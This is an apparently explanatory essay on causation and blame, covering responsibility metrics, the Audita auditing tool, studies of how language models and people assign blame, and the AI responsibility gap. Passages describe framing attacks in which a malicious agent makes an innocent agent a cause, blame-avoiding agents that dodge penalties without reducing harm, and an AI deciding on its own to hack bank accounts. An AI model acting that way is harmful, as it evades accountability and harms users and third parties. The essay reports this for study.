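If Ada and Cleo both order valves to open and either tank is enough to flood the cellar, each gets a score of 1/2, as under Chockler and Halpern's formula. If Cleo's valve jams, the production test excludes her order, even if it looks identical to Ada's in the log, and Ada gets a score of 1. The test resembles a process theory of causation, while the grading follows a dependence theory.

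Audita gives a missing message its own variable only if a registered duty required someone to send it. If Ben should have given an order to clear the drain, the missing order would get a variable, but a passer-by's silence would not. Audita therefore has to establish an obligation before it can assess whether an omission was a cause, as on Gunnemyr and Touborg's account of omissions.

Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models solving mathematical word problems, and on simulated robot accidents with structures taken from real accident reports. The table shows how far each method's scores were from the correct ones, so 0 is perfect. Shapley-value attribution uses the same rule as Friedenberg and Halpern's method for groups.

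| Method | Language-model teams | Simulated accidents |
|---|---|---|
| A language model names one culprit | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Change one message at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley-value attribution | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita with duties | 0.170 | 0.000 |

A version of Audita that was not given the right answers to the mathematical problems did slightly better still, at 0.159. Blaming a single model worked badly partly because more than one was usually at fault. In 138 of the 145 failures, one model made a mistake and another, responsible for combining the answers properly, passed it on.

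The correct scores for the language-model teams came from the same theory Audita uses, a version of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility that takes duties into account. The tests therefore show that Audita applies its theory accurately, but not that people would agree with the theory. Without its duties, Audita did no better on those teams than a method that changes one message at a time. Its findings also depend heavily on who writes the duties, since changing only the standard of duty reversed the finding on culpability in 69.8 per cent of cases.

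Audita also depends on being able to rerun events. On 184 existing logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 40.8 per cent of the time, compared with 41.3 to 51.1 per cent for language models. Its exact search can handle only about eight candidate causes in a second.

The causal model comes largely from the agents' own citations, and a malicious agent can exploit this. Suppose a pump controller floods the cellar only when Ada's routine message arrives, and cites her message when it does. Her message is then a genuine but-for cause of the flood. Du and Chen simulated 600 attacks that made an innocent agent a cause in similar ways. The victim's degree of responsibility rose to 1 every time, but the program never classified the victim as culpable, because the victim had breached no duty.

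Mu and Najib start from a model of every move the agents could make, instead of a log. They adapt the NESS test to strategies, so an agent is responsible for a crash if its strategy is a necessary part of a set of strategies that guarantees the crash. They then use the Shapley value to measure each agent's degree of responsibility, assuming that the agents outside a group do their best to prevent the crash.

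Mu and Najib also provide a logic in which a designer can write requirements such as "this car's degree of responsibility for a crash within two steps is at most 0.1". A program can then check whether the model meets them. Mu and Najib prove that the memory needed for this check grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, though the check could still take a very long time. They give worked examples but no experiments.

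### Would an agent that avoids blame behave well?

Mu and Najib also let agents take their own responsibility into account when choosing a strategy. Each agent maximises its expected reward minus λ times its degree of responsibility, where the designer chooses λ.

Mu and Najib's example of two cars at a snowy junction shows how much an agent's behaviour depends on λ, the weight it gives to responsibility. The second car gets a reward of 1 for braking and 3 for driving on, and loses 1 in a crash. If the first car brakes, the chance of a crash is 0.12 when the second also brakes and 0.20 when it drives on. The expected reward is therefore 2.8 for driving on and 0.88 for braking. The second car's degree of responsibility for driving on is 0.08, so it will brake only if λ is greater than 24. In the example λ is 10, so the car drives on despite the penalty for responsibility.

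In the published solution, the cars instead brake with probabilities of 0.42 and 0.625. But that solution relies on an expression that gives the first car no responsibility even when neither car brakes, while the paper's own definition gives it 0.64 in that case.

A larger λ would make the second car brake, but an agent could still reduce its own blame without reducing harm. For example, each of Friedenberg and Halpern's fishermen has a degree of blameworthiness near 0, so avoiding blame gives him no reason to stop overfishing. Trying to avoid *causing* the harm can be worse, as when Beckers's second assassin minimises his chance of causing the explosion by making the explosion certain. If a rescue robot's causal model leaves out omissions, the robot can always avoid blame by staying where it is.

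An agent may also benefit from ignorance. Suppose designers penalise a robot only after a real flood, in proportion to how likely it thought the flood was. A robot that opens the valve without reading the red tag will think a flood unlikely, so its penalty will be small even if the cellar floods. If it reads the tag, it must either risk a much larger penalty or leave the tank dirty. Judging the robot by what a careful agent would have known removes this incentive, but somebody then has to decide what a careful agent would have known.

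Under Audita, an agent is never culpable if its recorded conduct met all its registered duties. This protects agents that others try to frame, but an agent whose only goal was to avoid culpability would have no reason to prevent a harm if it had no registered duty to do so. Du and Chen prove that, as long as agents can follow every rule and still make honest mistakes, no standard based only on recorded conduct can clear every agent that followed the rules and also catch every error that caused harm.

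It therefore seems safer to have a machine minimise expected harm, and to use blame afterwards to decide what to fix. There is some evidence that blame helps with this. In Du and Chen's simulations, a single repair guided by Audita's findings prevented 2.4 times as much physical harm as a random repair with the same budget.

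## Do language models judge blame as people do?

A program such as Audita judges blame by rules that somebody wrote. Nobody writes such rules for a large language model, but it can still rate how much blame Ada deserves when given a description of the flood. It learned to produce such answers from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about who was at fault. Its verdicts may therefore resemble people's without depending on the same considerations.

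In an early comparison, *MoCa* (2023), Nie and colleagues measured how closely language models agree with people on causal and moral judgement tasks. Later researchers have focused on blame itself, and some have examined the models' internal workings.

### How closely the verdicts match

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, published in October 2026 by Zhaoxin Yu, Qingchao Kong, Dajun Zeng and Wenji Mao, is the fullest test of how language models judge blame. Some of the stories it uses follow 11 templates from research on blame, and the rest are rewritten Reddit posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

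In one story, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings and lets a platoon leader choose. The platoon leader and a soldier know that workers are cleaning inside one of the buildings, but the general doesn't. The platoon leader picks that building, and the strike injures the workers. The model rates how responsible each of the three is, and separately how much blame each deserves, as high, medium, low or none.

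The human ratings come from two social psychologists, who worked independently in Chinese and English. They agreed on 86.8 per cent of 8,800 questions, and Yu and colleagues kept only those 7,639. The standard is therefore two experts' opinion on cases clear enough for them to agree on.

Yu and colleagues tested 32 models and scored them in two ways. Exact agreement is the share of questions on which a model gives the same rating as the experts. Rank agreement is how closely a model's ordering of the people in a story matches the experts' ordering, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

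| | Responsibility | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement, average model | 43.1% | 39.8% |
| Exact agreement, best model | 56.9% (GPT-5-mini) | 60.0% (Grok-4.3) |
| Exact agreement from always answering "high" | 42.7% | 31.5% |
| Rank agreement, average model | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Rank agreement, best model | 0.59 (Step-3.7-flash) | 0.70 (Grok-4.3) |

The average model matches the experts' responsibility ratings no better than a program that always answers "high", their most common rating. Rank agreement is more informative, because a program can't score well on it by giving everyone the same rating. Models' rankings agree with the experts' more on blame than on responsibility. Models often identify who behaved worse, but their ratings differ from the experts' in severity.

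Language models match human judgements less closely when a story involves a chain of command. Grok-4.3's rank agreement on responsibility is 0.67 when the people in a story have no relevant ties, and 0.32 when one gives another orders. The two experts also agreed with each other less often about the stories with orders.

Larger models match the experts better. Among the 23 open models, which have between 0.5 and 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the logarithm of size accounts for 77 per cent of the variation in exact agreement and 81 per cent in rank agreement. Training also matters, as three successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, scored 37.8, 42.3 and 48.4 per cent on responsibility.

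The nine models that Yu and colleagues accessed through company services averaged 54.5 per cent on responsibility and 52.6 per cent on blame. Several were small, cheap versions, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher. Asking models to reason step by step raised average exact agreement from 40.5 to 43.1 per cent. Telling them to think about five specific considerations helped less.

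### Reading the considerations from inside

The five considerations are intention, voluntariness (acting without coercion or orders), foreknowledge (the same as foreseeability), controllability (having the practical means to prevent the harm) and obligation. They come from theories of blame, including the Path Model.

"Intention" here is narrower than intentionality in Malle's model because it covers only the action, not the harm. Ada opens the valve deliberately to rinse her tank, so she counts as acting with intention even if the flood is an accident. We can therefore learn little from results on this dimension about whether a model distinguishes harm done out of spite from accidental harm.

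Yu and colleagues tested whether they could read each consideration from a model's internal states. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, z, called a hidden state. The researchers took the state from which the model was about to produce its rating and trained a simple classifier, or probe, on it:

p(consideration present) = σ(w · z + b)

The weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the probe can predict from z whether the person in the story had a duty, the state contains that information in an easily readable form. For the template stories, the researchers trained each probe on seven types of event and tested it on an eighth, so it couldn't succeed by relying on a familiar plot.

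They did this with five small models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the three largest, the probes identified intention and obligation with nearly 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Foreknowledge was harder to identify, and results for voluntariness and controllability varied between models.

Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance, as expected. In most layers of the three largest models, probes trained on the true labels also beat a classifier given only short strings of letters from the story. They did not consistently beat it in the two smallest models, where the probes may partly be detecting wording.

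A model might contain this information without using it. To find out, Yu and colleagues changed the hidden state and checked whether the rating changed:

new z = z ± αv

Here v is the direction in which the probe's evidence for one consideration increases, after removing its overlap with the others, and α is the size of the push along v. Pushing towards "this person had a duty" should raise blame, and pushing the other way should lower it. An effect counted only if the rating moved as predicted on significantly more than half of the questions when compared with each of the unedited model, a random push of the same size, and a push derived from shuffled labels.

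Intention and obligation passed for both ratings in all five models, at both 60 and 80 per cent of the way through the layers. Of the 50 combinations of model, rating and consideration, 33 passed at 60 per cent, compared with six at 20 per cent and nine in the final layer. Controllability passed least often. In the Qwen models, foreknowledge significantly changed ratings of responsibility but not of blame, which is odd given how much people's blame depends on what the person being blamed knew.

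These results are good evidence that the directions affect the verdict, but weaker evidence about what the directions represent. Just before a model answers, its hidden state presumably also encodes the answer it is about to give. People with a duty tend to get more blame, so a probe for duty could partly be detecting a high blame rating. Pushing along the probe's direction would then raise the rating because the direction partly encodes the rating itself. Removing the overlap between considerations should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it.

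Yu and colleagues also trained probes at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. These probes detected the considerations at least as accurately on average (73.8 per cent against 71.1). Pushes at that point still changed some final ratings, mostly in the Llama models, but the effects were inconsistent.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) raises a related problem in a study of 14 open models. A component that changes a moral answer may respond to moral content, to any judgement about what someone ought to do, or merely to a cue word.

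A similar experiment concerns Knobe's finding that people call harmful side effects intentional more readily than helpful ones. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) found this asymmetry in three open models after fine-tuning, the further training that makes a model follow instructions and suit its users. The asymmetry was weak before fine-tuning, and it disappeared when they replaced the fine-tuned model's state at one critical layer with the state from the original model.

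They conclude that the bias is localised in particular layers. But the state at any layer carries forward what the earlier layers computed, so the swap also undoes the effects of fine-tuning on those earlier layers. The experiment does suggest that this resemblance to human judgement comes largely from fine-tuning.

### The same verdict with different motives

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, September 2026) compared five models with two groups of people, of 125 and 742. The models and the people read about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper, then rated the physician's character and possible motives on six-point scales. The table shows how much the average rating changed when the physician reported the fraud rather than keeping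 quiet, using the smaller human group and the matching version of the story.

| | Moral character | Wish to help others | Wish to harm a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +2.21 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

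People and models both judged a physician more favourably for reporting the fraud. People saw the report as a duty and suspected some hostility, but they didn't see a greater wish to help, whereas every model did. In four of the five models, hostile motives were also less closely associated with a negative judgement of the physician's character than they were in people.

Judging character is not the same as assigning blame. Everyone also gave all the ratings together, so the study can't show whether anyone inferred a motive before judging the physician. Still, a researcher who compared only the verdicts would miss a large disagreement about motives. This could matter a great deal for blame, because in the Path Model, blame for deliberate harm depends on the agent's reasons.

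A model that agrees with people on one version of a story may also differ from them when the story changes. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas about breaking a moral rule and compared their answers with those of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. GPT-4o-mini matched people's preferences in 65 per cent of the original dilemmas, and OpenHermes in 35 per cent. Yet when the researchers spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule or described the victims' suffering vividly, OpenHermes's answers shifted more like people's than GPT-4o-mini's did. With only 20 dilemmas, the difference between the two models may be due to chance.

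### How easily a verdict changes

Even the agreement on verdicts depends on how someone tells the story. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had one model rewrite 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum without changing the underlying conflict, and had four others judge who was at fault. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the weather, altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts, which is about how often the models change their answers when asked again. Changing the point of view altered 24.3 per cent.

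On average, verdicts that blamed everyone or no one changed 2.7 times as often as those that blamed one person. Across all the rewrites, models abandoned "no one is at fault" 54.0 per cent of the time and "everyone is at fault" 50.6 per cent, compared with 29.8 per cent when they had blamed only the narrator and 8.9 per cent when they had blamed only the other person.

Some of this is probably because some cases were closer calls. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. After the rewriter replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. The most common verdict, "the other person is at fault" (55.6 per cent of the original verdicts), also has an advantage, since a model with unstable verdicts will tend to return to it.

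The form of the question mattered even more. When the models had to choose from fixed verdicts, they blamed the narrator alone 38.2 per cent of the time. When they saw the post without any instructions, that fell to 9.2 per cent, and they mostly offered support and advice. No people judged the rewritten posts, so the study doesn't show that models are more changeable than humans.

These results affect how to read the October benchmark, because Yu and colleagues also offered fixed answers and retold their Reddit posts in the third person. In the fragility study, third-person retelling changed 27.3 per cent of verdicts, more than any other rewrite. The experts read the same retold stories as the models, so the comparison is fair, but the models might have scored differently on the original posts.

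Models also change moral answers under social pressure. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On moral questions, the models abandoned answers that matched the benchmark roughly 37 per cent of the time, and corrected answers that didn't match it at about the same rate. But they had initially matched the benchmark on only half of the two-choice moral questions, so they had little basis for telling helpful pressure from misleading pressure.

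### Would a model blame someone who caused nothing?

Yu and colleagues treat causation as part of the background to each story, not as one of the October benchmark's five considerations. They don't label who caused the harm or vary causation separately, so the probes can't show whether a model requires causation before it assigns blame. They also test each consideration separately, so the results can't show whether obligation matters mainly for accidents, as it does in the Path Model.

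*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) examines causal reasoning but not blame. Suppose either heavy rain or Ada's tank could have flooded the cellar. If we learn that it rained heavily, we should think it less likely that Ada's tank was involved, an inference called explaining away. People make this inference only weakly, while most of the models make it strongly. Even a model that assigned blame by the same rule as people could suspect Ada less than they would, because it reasons differently about the cause.

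Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked language models about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has a history of heavy drinking, smoking or drug use. Across 19 configurations, the models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.42 for people in an earlier study. But the models were much less willing than people to say that the patient was at fault for not getting the kidney.

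Hosseini and colleagues compare this with Malle's distinction between judging a cause and evaluating a person. The models' fairness ratings may explain it more simply. The models rated it unfair to decide by past behaviour (5.6 out of 7, against 3.9 for people), and they mostly chose to allocate the kidney at random. A model that rates the patient's treatment as unfair could be less likely to fault the patient for the result, whoever caused the illness.

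The study also included hip replacement, where smoking makes recovery harder but doesn't cause the disease. The models held smokers much less responsible for the disease in this case than in the kidney and lung cancer cases. We would expect this if blame requires perceived causation. However, "responsible for the disease" can simply mean "caused the disease", and there were no human ratings to compare with the models' ratings.

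When a language model's verdicts match people's, they are useful for predicting what people will say about similar cases. The match is poor evidence that the model reaches its verdicts as people do, because quite different rules give the same verdicts in ordinary cases. One rule might require establishing that Ada caused the flood before considering anything else, while another might involve adding up everything that counts against her. Under either rule, Ada is to blame if she is spiteful and her water floods the cellar, and a passer-by who had nothing to do with the flood is not. To tell the rules apart, researchers need cases in which Ada is malicious but doesn't cause the flood, or causes it without malice.

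Researchers could compare models with people by adapting Cushman's experiments. Ada opens a valve in every story, but she means to flood the cellar only in some. Each story ends in one of three ways: her water floods the cellar, her water drains safely but a burst main floods the cellar, or the cellar stays dry. In separate conversations, the researchers ask the model whether Ada caused the flood, how much blame she deserves for the flood, and how much she deserves for what she tried to do. Cushman asked a single question about blame, which did not separate the last two judgements. The stories should be new, because the published ones are probably in the models' training data.

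Let C be 1 if the model judges that Ada caused the flood and 0 if it doesn't, and let M be her malice. The two rules then predict different blame for the flood:

causation as a precondition: blame = C × (a + bM)

causation as one factor among several: blame = a + bM + cC

When the burst main is responsible, Ada gets no blame for the flood under the precondition rule, however malicious she was, whereas under the additive rule her blame increases with her malice. Blame for the attempt should stay high under both rules. If it does, the model isn't just becoming lenient whenever it reads about another cause. A version in which Ada's and Cleo's tanks are each enough to flood the cellar would show whether the model recognises causes that fail the but-for test. Each story also needs several retellings from different points of view, and people should judge the same wording as the model.

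With an open model, researchers could add a probe for causation, trained on the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, where it is less likely to pick up the coming verdict. If causation is a precondition for blame, pushing that state towards "Ada didn't cause the flood" should remove blame for the flood but not for the attempt. Pushing it towards malice should not change blame for a flood she didn't cause.

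This would test whether a model's blame for an outcome depends on causation, but not whether its judgement of causation comes first. To test that, researchers could follow Guglielmo and Malle by telling the model only that a cellar has flooded and recording the questions it generates. Even if the questions came in the same order as people's, that would be weak evidence, since the model could have learned the order from the many conversations in which people ask who did something before asking why.

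## Do people blame machines under the same conditions as humans?

Suppose Ada's firm gives her job to an AI system that decides when to rinse the tanks. The system opens the valve, the drain is blocked and the cellar floods. The system is as much a but-for cause of the flood as Ada was. A cat that knocked the valve open would be one too, but a cat isn't eligible for blame. Anyone who blames the system must think it is more like Ada than like the cat, perhaps because they think it knew about the blockage or should have checked.

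### Is a robot the kind of thing people blame?

Many people don't see a machine as a moral agent, so they never consider what it knew. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2019) asked 720 people to judge a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system deciding whether to fire a missile. When participants explained their ratings, 51 per cent denied that the drone was a moral agent and 29 per cent denied that the AI was, with comments such as "it's a machine". Most of these people gave it little or no blame, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. The published comparison between humans and machines therefore covers only people who accept that a machine can be a moral agent.

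People who do accept that machines can be blamed seem to judge them by the criteria they apply to humans. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether anyone fell ill. Jarvis's knowledge strongly affected how wrong people thought the act was, while the type of agent had no significant overall effect. People also blamed the three agents to a fairly similar degree. Participants could have said that the robot only "knew" in inverted commas, but they mostly didn't.

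A second experiment in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) varied what the robot, Jarvis, could understand. All 347 participants read that Jarvis was aware of a 20 per cent chance of pollution and used the fertiliser anyway. The simplest Jarvis had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". A more advanced version had those concepts, could hold a conversation and could work out what people were thinking. The most advanced version also had something like emotions.

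Participants were much less willing to say that the simplest robot knew it was putting people at risk, and they blamed it less than the other two. Adding emotions made no further difference. This fits the Path Model, since all three robots did the same thing and blame depended on what people thought the robot could know. Kneer and Stuart conclude that a robot needs a "theory of mind", an understanding of other people's mental states, before people will blame it. But the more advanced robots also had extra concepts and better language, and either might have been enough to make people blame them more.

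Participants thought the three robots' actions were about equally wrong. So people may be willing to say that a machine broke a norm but not to blame it.

The wording of these stories may also partly explain the results. Participants hear that Jarvis "knows" something or can make decisions, so they don't have to decide whether a robot has a mind. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* removed mental language from its stories and clarified the question about responsibility. Its participants saw good consequences as more intentional than bad ones, for both robots and humans, which is the opposite of Knobe's finding about side effects.

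### The same dilemma for a human and a robot

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments with 316 people in total. In the scenario, a repairman or a repair robot in a coal mine sees a runaway train carrying four miners. Diverting the train would save them but kill another miner on a side track. The table shows the second experiment's results, with blame out of 100.

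| Decision | Called the human's decision wrong | Called the robot's decision wrong | Blame for the human | Blame for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the train | 49% | 13% | 60 | 40 |
| Do nothing | 15% | 30% | 12 | 29 |

Participants blamed the human more for diverting the train and the robot more for doing nothing. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found more evidence of this asymmetry in three further studies. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz report similar judgements in the United States and Japan in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*.

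In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle rewrote the story so that hitting the single miner slowed the train, and the difference disappeared. The 199 participants blamed the agent more for diverting the train than for doing nothing (41.6 against 21.5), whether the agent was a human or a robot. Scheutz and Malle suggest that people judge humans and robots alike when the agent uses one person's death as a means of saving others. However, the new story also emphasized the lives saved more, so the change in wording might explain the result.

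Malle and colleagues returned to the question in *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (*Cognition*, 2025). Across 13 studies, people held humans and robots to broadly similar norms. The one robust difference was that they blamed humans less than robots for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. This may be because people sympathise more with a human than with a robot facing an impossible choice, but the evidence for this explanation was mixed.

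In the missile experiments, participants also applied similar norms to humans and machines but blamed them differently. Commanders have approved a missile strike that would kill terrorists who are about to attack, but might also kill a child. In the second and third studies, 80 to 83 per cent of participants thought the agent should fire, whether it was a human, a drone or an AI. Yet they blamed the human pilot relatively more for cancelling the strike, and relatively less for launching it, than they blamed the machines.

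Malle and colleagues think this is because people see the pilot as part of a chain of command, where obeying orders helps justify firing and cancelling means going against the commanders. When the researchers gave the pilot full authority to decide, the extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5. The drop fits their explanation but was not quite statistically significant (p = .07).

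If they are right, people accept different justifications for what humans and machines do, and justifications belong to a late step in the Path Model. The machine and the human have the same causal role in each of these dilemmas, so none of them tests whether people require a machine to have caused the harm before they blame it.

### When a human and a machine both make a mistake

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked 786 people about a car that kills a pedestrian. The car has a main driver and a standby driver, and either can be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver is steering safely until the standby driver takes over and swerves into the pedestrian. In these stories, participants blamed the standby driver far more than the main driver, and it made no reliable difference which of them was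 human.

In other stories, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the standby driver fails to intervene. Both have made a mistake, but participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine on a 100-point scale. A second study with 382 people found almost the same gap, but three later studies found gaps of 3 to 11 points.

The machine's rating depended on its partner. As main driver, it scored 57 with a human on standby and 68 with another machine on standby, although it did the same thing in both cases. These ratings combine blame with causal responsibility, so they don't show whether a human partner makes the machine seem less of a cause or only less blameworthy.

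The human's duty to supervise the machine can't fully explain why the human gets more blame, because the human also got more blame when the machine was on standby to catch the human's mistakes. The researcher M. C. Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone", meaning the nearest human operator takes more than a fair share of the responsibility.

Recent work suggests that people sometimes blame humans and machines in the same way. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine acted independently. People put more blame on whichever agent broke a norm, and the size of this effect did not differ between humans and machines. In the third study, more blame for one agent went with less blame for the other, regardless of which was the machine.

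### The machine, its user and its developer

In a story from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), a user called Henry Brown asks an AI system to "generate money quickly", and it decides to do so by hacking bank accounts. The story is plausible, since AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into outside organisations by 2026. In other versions, Brown tells the AI to hack the bank, or the AI chooses both the goal and the method. In a further experiment, the AI gives the instructions and a human does the hacking. The table shows the average ratings out of 100.

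| Who decides what | AI as cause | Human as cause | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hack, AI carries it out | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chooses the goal and the method | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |
| AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 56 | 84 | 57 | 87 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 27 | 93 | 26 | 94 |

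In the first three rows the AI does the hacking, so it is closer to the harm than Brown is. But closeness alone does not determine the main cause, because Brown is the main cause when he orders the hack, unlike the instigators in the hired-gun studies.

Carro and Lagnado think autonomy explains the difference. A hired gunman can refuse, whereas an AI following an order may seem more like a tool. The AI's ratings jumped when it chose the method, which fits their explanation, but letting it choose the goal as well made no further difference. They didn't measure how autonomous people thought the AI was, so the explanation is a plausible guess.

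The results also bear on whether people judge cause before anything else. The AI breaks into the same bank accounts in the first two rows, but its average causal rating rises from 62 to 80 when it chooses to do so. Its blame rating rises more, from 47 to 74. As with the hired gunmen, people's judgement of how large a part an agent played seems to depend partly on what it decided.

Ratings of foreseeability mostly followed the same pattern as ratings of cause and blame, except when Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer discovers in testing that the system can attack banks but releases it anyway to beat competitors, and Brown then orders the hack. Participants thought the developer was best placed to foresee the harm, but they blamed Brown more, presumably because he intended the harm.

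In another version, the developer skips the safety tests and the AI decides on its own to hack the bank. Participants saw the developer and the AI as causes to about the same degree, even though the developer was much further from the theft. They also rated Brown lower than participants had in the study without a developer, while ratings of the AI hardly changed.

Brown got less blame, too, when the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the AI chose the method, this description lowered his average blame from 50 to 28, although he had done nothing different. Participants rated each agent on a separate scale, so blaming one more didn't require blaming another less. A company could therefore change how much blame its customers get by describing its product in more detail.

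Kneer and Stuart claim that a sophisticated machine can also reduce the blame placed on the company that uses it. In their fertiliser study, the farming company got somewhat less blame when its robot was more advanced, but the effect was not quite significant (p = .055). A simpler explanation is that the question was how much blame the company deserved for putting the robot in charge of the fields, and it is more careless to give that job to a robot with no concept of human health than to a more advanced one.

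A court would not let jurors assign fault to a machine, because it isn't a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what then happens to the blame. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases about accidents, such as an AI system leaking a manuscript or deleting a company's data. The jurors divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the company deploying the system and the AI system.

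About 36 per cent of jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One gave it 65 per cent because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Another gave it less because teaching the system was the company's job. Jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they personally used were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI in the story.

The researchers then told the jurors that the AI could not be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 73 per cent of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with some of the AI's share. Much of this came from scaling the remaining shares up to 100 per cent, but in 27 per cent of cases the victim or user got more than proportional scaling would have given them. Victims could lose compensation as a result, because courts often reduce it by the victim's own share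 of the fault.

The study also tested the Path Model. Jurors said whether each person or company had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. When the model implied that one party deserved more blame than another, that party got at least as much fault as the other in 84 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent when the researchers shuffled the shares of fault. The model was much worse at predicting when two parties would get similar shares. Jurors answered the questions about causation, duty and prevention just before dividing the fault, which may have encouraged them to use the same considerations.

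### The responsibility gap

People's readiness to blame a machine doesn't show that anyone deserves the blame. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn from experience create a responsibility gap, because their makers and users can no longer predict or control what they do. Applied to the flood, the argument goes like this:

1. The AI system caused the flood, but it isn't eligible for blame.
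2. The developer and the firm are eligible for blame, but they could not have foreseen or controlled what the system did.
3. Nobody deserves blame for a harm they could not have foreseen or controlled.
4. So nobody deserves blame for the flood.

On this argument, the developer and the firm were still causes of the flood, because it would not have happened if nobody had built or installed the system. But they lacked foresight and control, so the responsibility gap is a case of causation without blame, which is consistent with the view that blame requires causation.

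Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon commits a war crime, it may be unfair to blame the programmers, who might have warned of its limitations, or the commander, who couldn't control which target it chose. He thinks holding the machine responsible makes no sense either, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer. He concludes that using these weapons would be wrong, since a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

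The most common reply challenges the second premise. The firm could foresee that a system with unpredictable behaviour might open a valve at the wrong time, even if it did not foresee this flood. It could have tested the system, fitted a sensor in the drain or told someone to watch. If it did none of this, it was negligent. Similarly, the driver Decina had no control during his seizure but was reckless to start driving.

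This reply works for many real accidents, but not if the developer and the firm took every reasonable precaution. It also works only if people can realistically carry out their duty of oversight. A worker with half a second to override the system has a duty to prevent the flood but not the capacity, so on the Path Model that worker shouldn't get much blame.

Another reply is that responsibility can be shared. Perhaps no single programmer, manager or user did enough to deserve blame for the whole flood, but each contributed to a careless way of working. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that we should usually see machines as partners working under human supervision, which makes the supervising humans responsible. Shared responsibility explains why a complicated supply chain is no excuse in itself, but it doesn't help if everybody in the chain was careful.

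Some philosophers deny the gap exists. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that our practices of holding others responsible are varied and flexible enough to cope with AI. One can also accept that nobody deserves blame but deny that this leaves a gap. If the firm took every reasonable precaution, the flood may simply be an accident, like a flood after a cloudburst. This seems right for a burst valve, but it is harder to accept if the machine chose to hack a bank, because that looks much more like wrongdoing than bad luck.

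Carro and Lagnado say their results run counter to the responsibility gap, since participants still held the developer responsible. But the gap is about who deserves blame, which a survey can't establish. The developer in their study had also either ignored a known danger or skipped the safety tests, so Matthias could agree that this developer was to blame.

Courts can close the financial part of the gap without finding anyone blameworthy. Nguyen and colleagues discuss making companies liable for their AI systems as they are for their employees. The law could also treat the systems as products. The European Union will apply strict liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence, to AI products released from 9 December 2026. The neighbour would then recover the cost of the furniture, but might still want somebody to blame.

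### Can a machine deserve blame?

Many philosophers think the idea of blaming a machine is "patently absurd", as the University of Zurich's Digital Society Initiative puts it in *New Publication*. Kęstutis Mosakas argues that a machine would have to be conscious to behave ethically. Others say machines only follow programmed rules and can't appreciate reasons. If either view is right, blaming an AI system for the flood is the same kind of mistake as blaming the valve.

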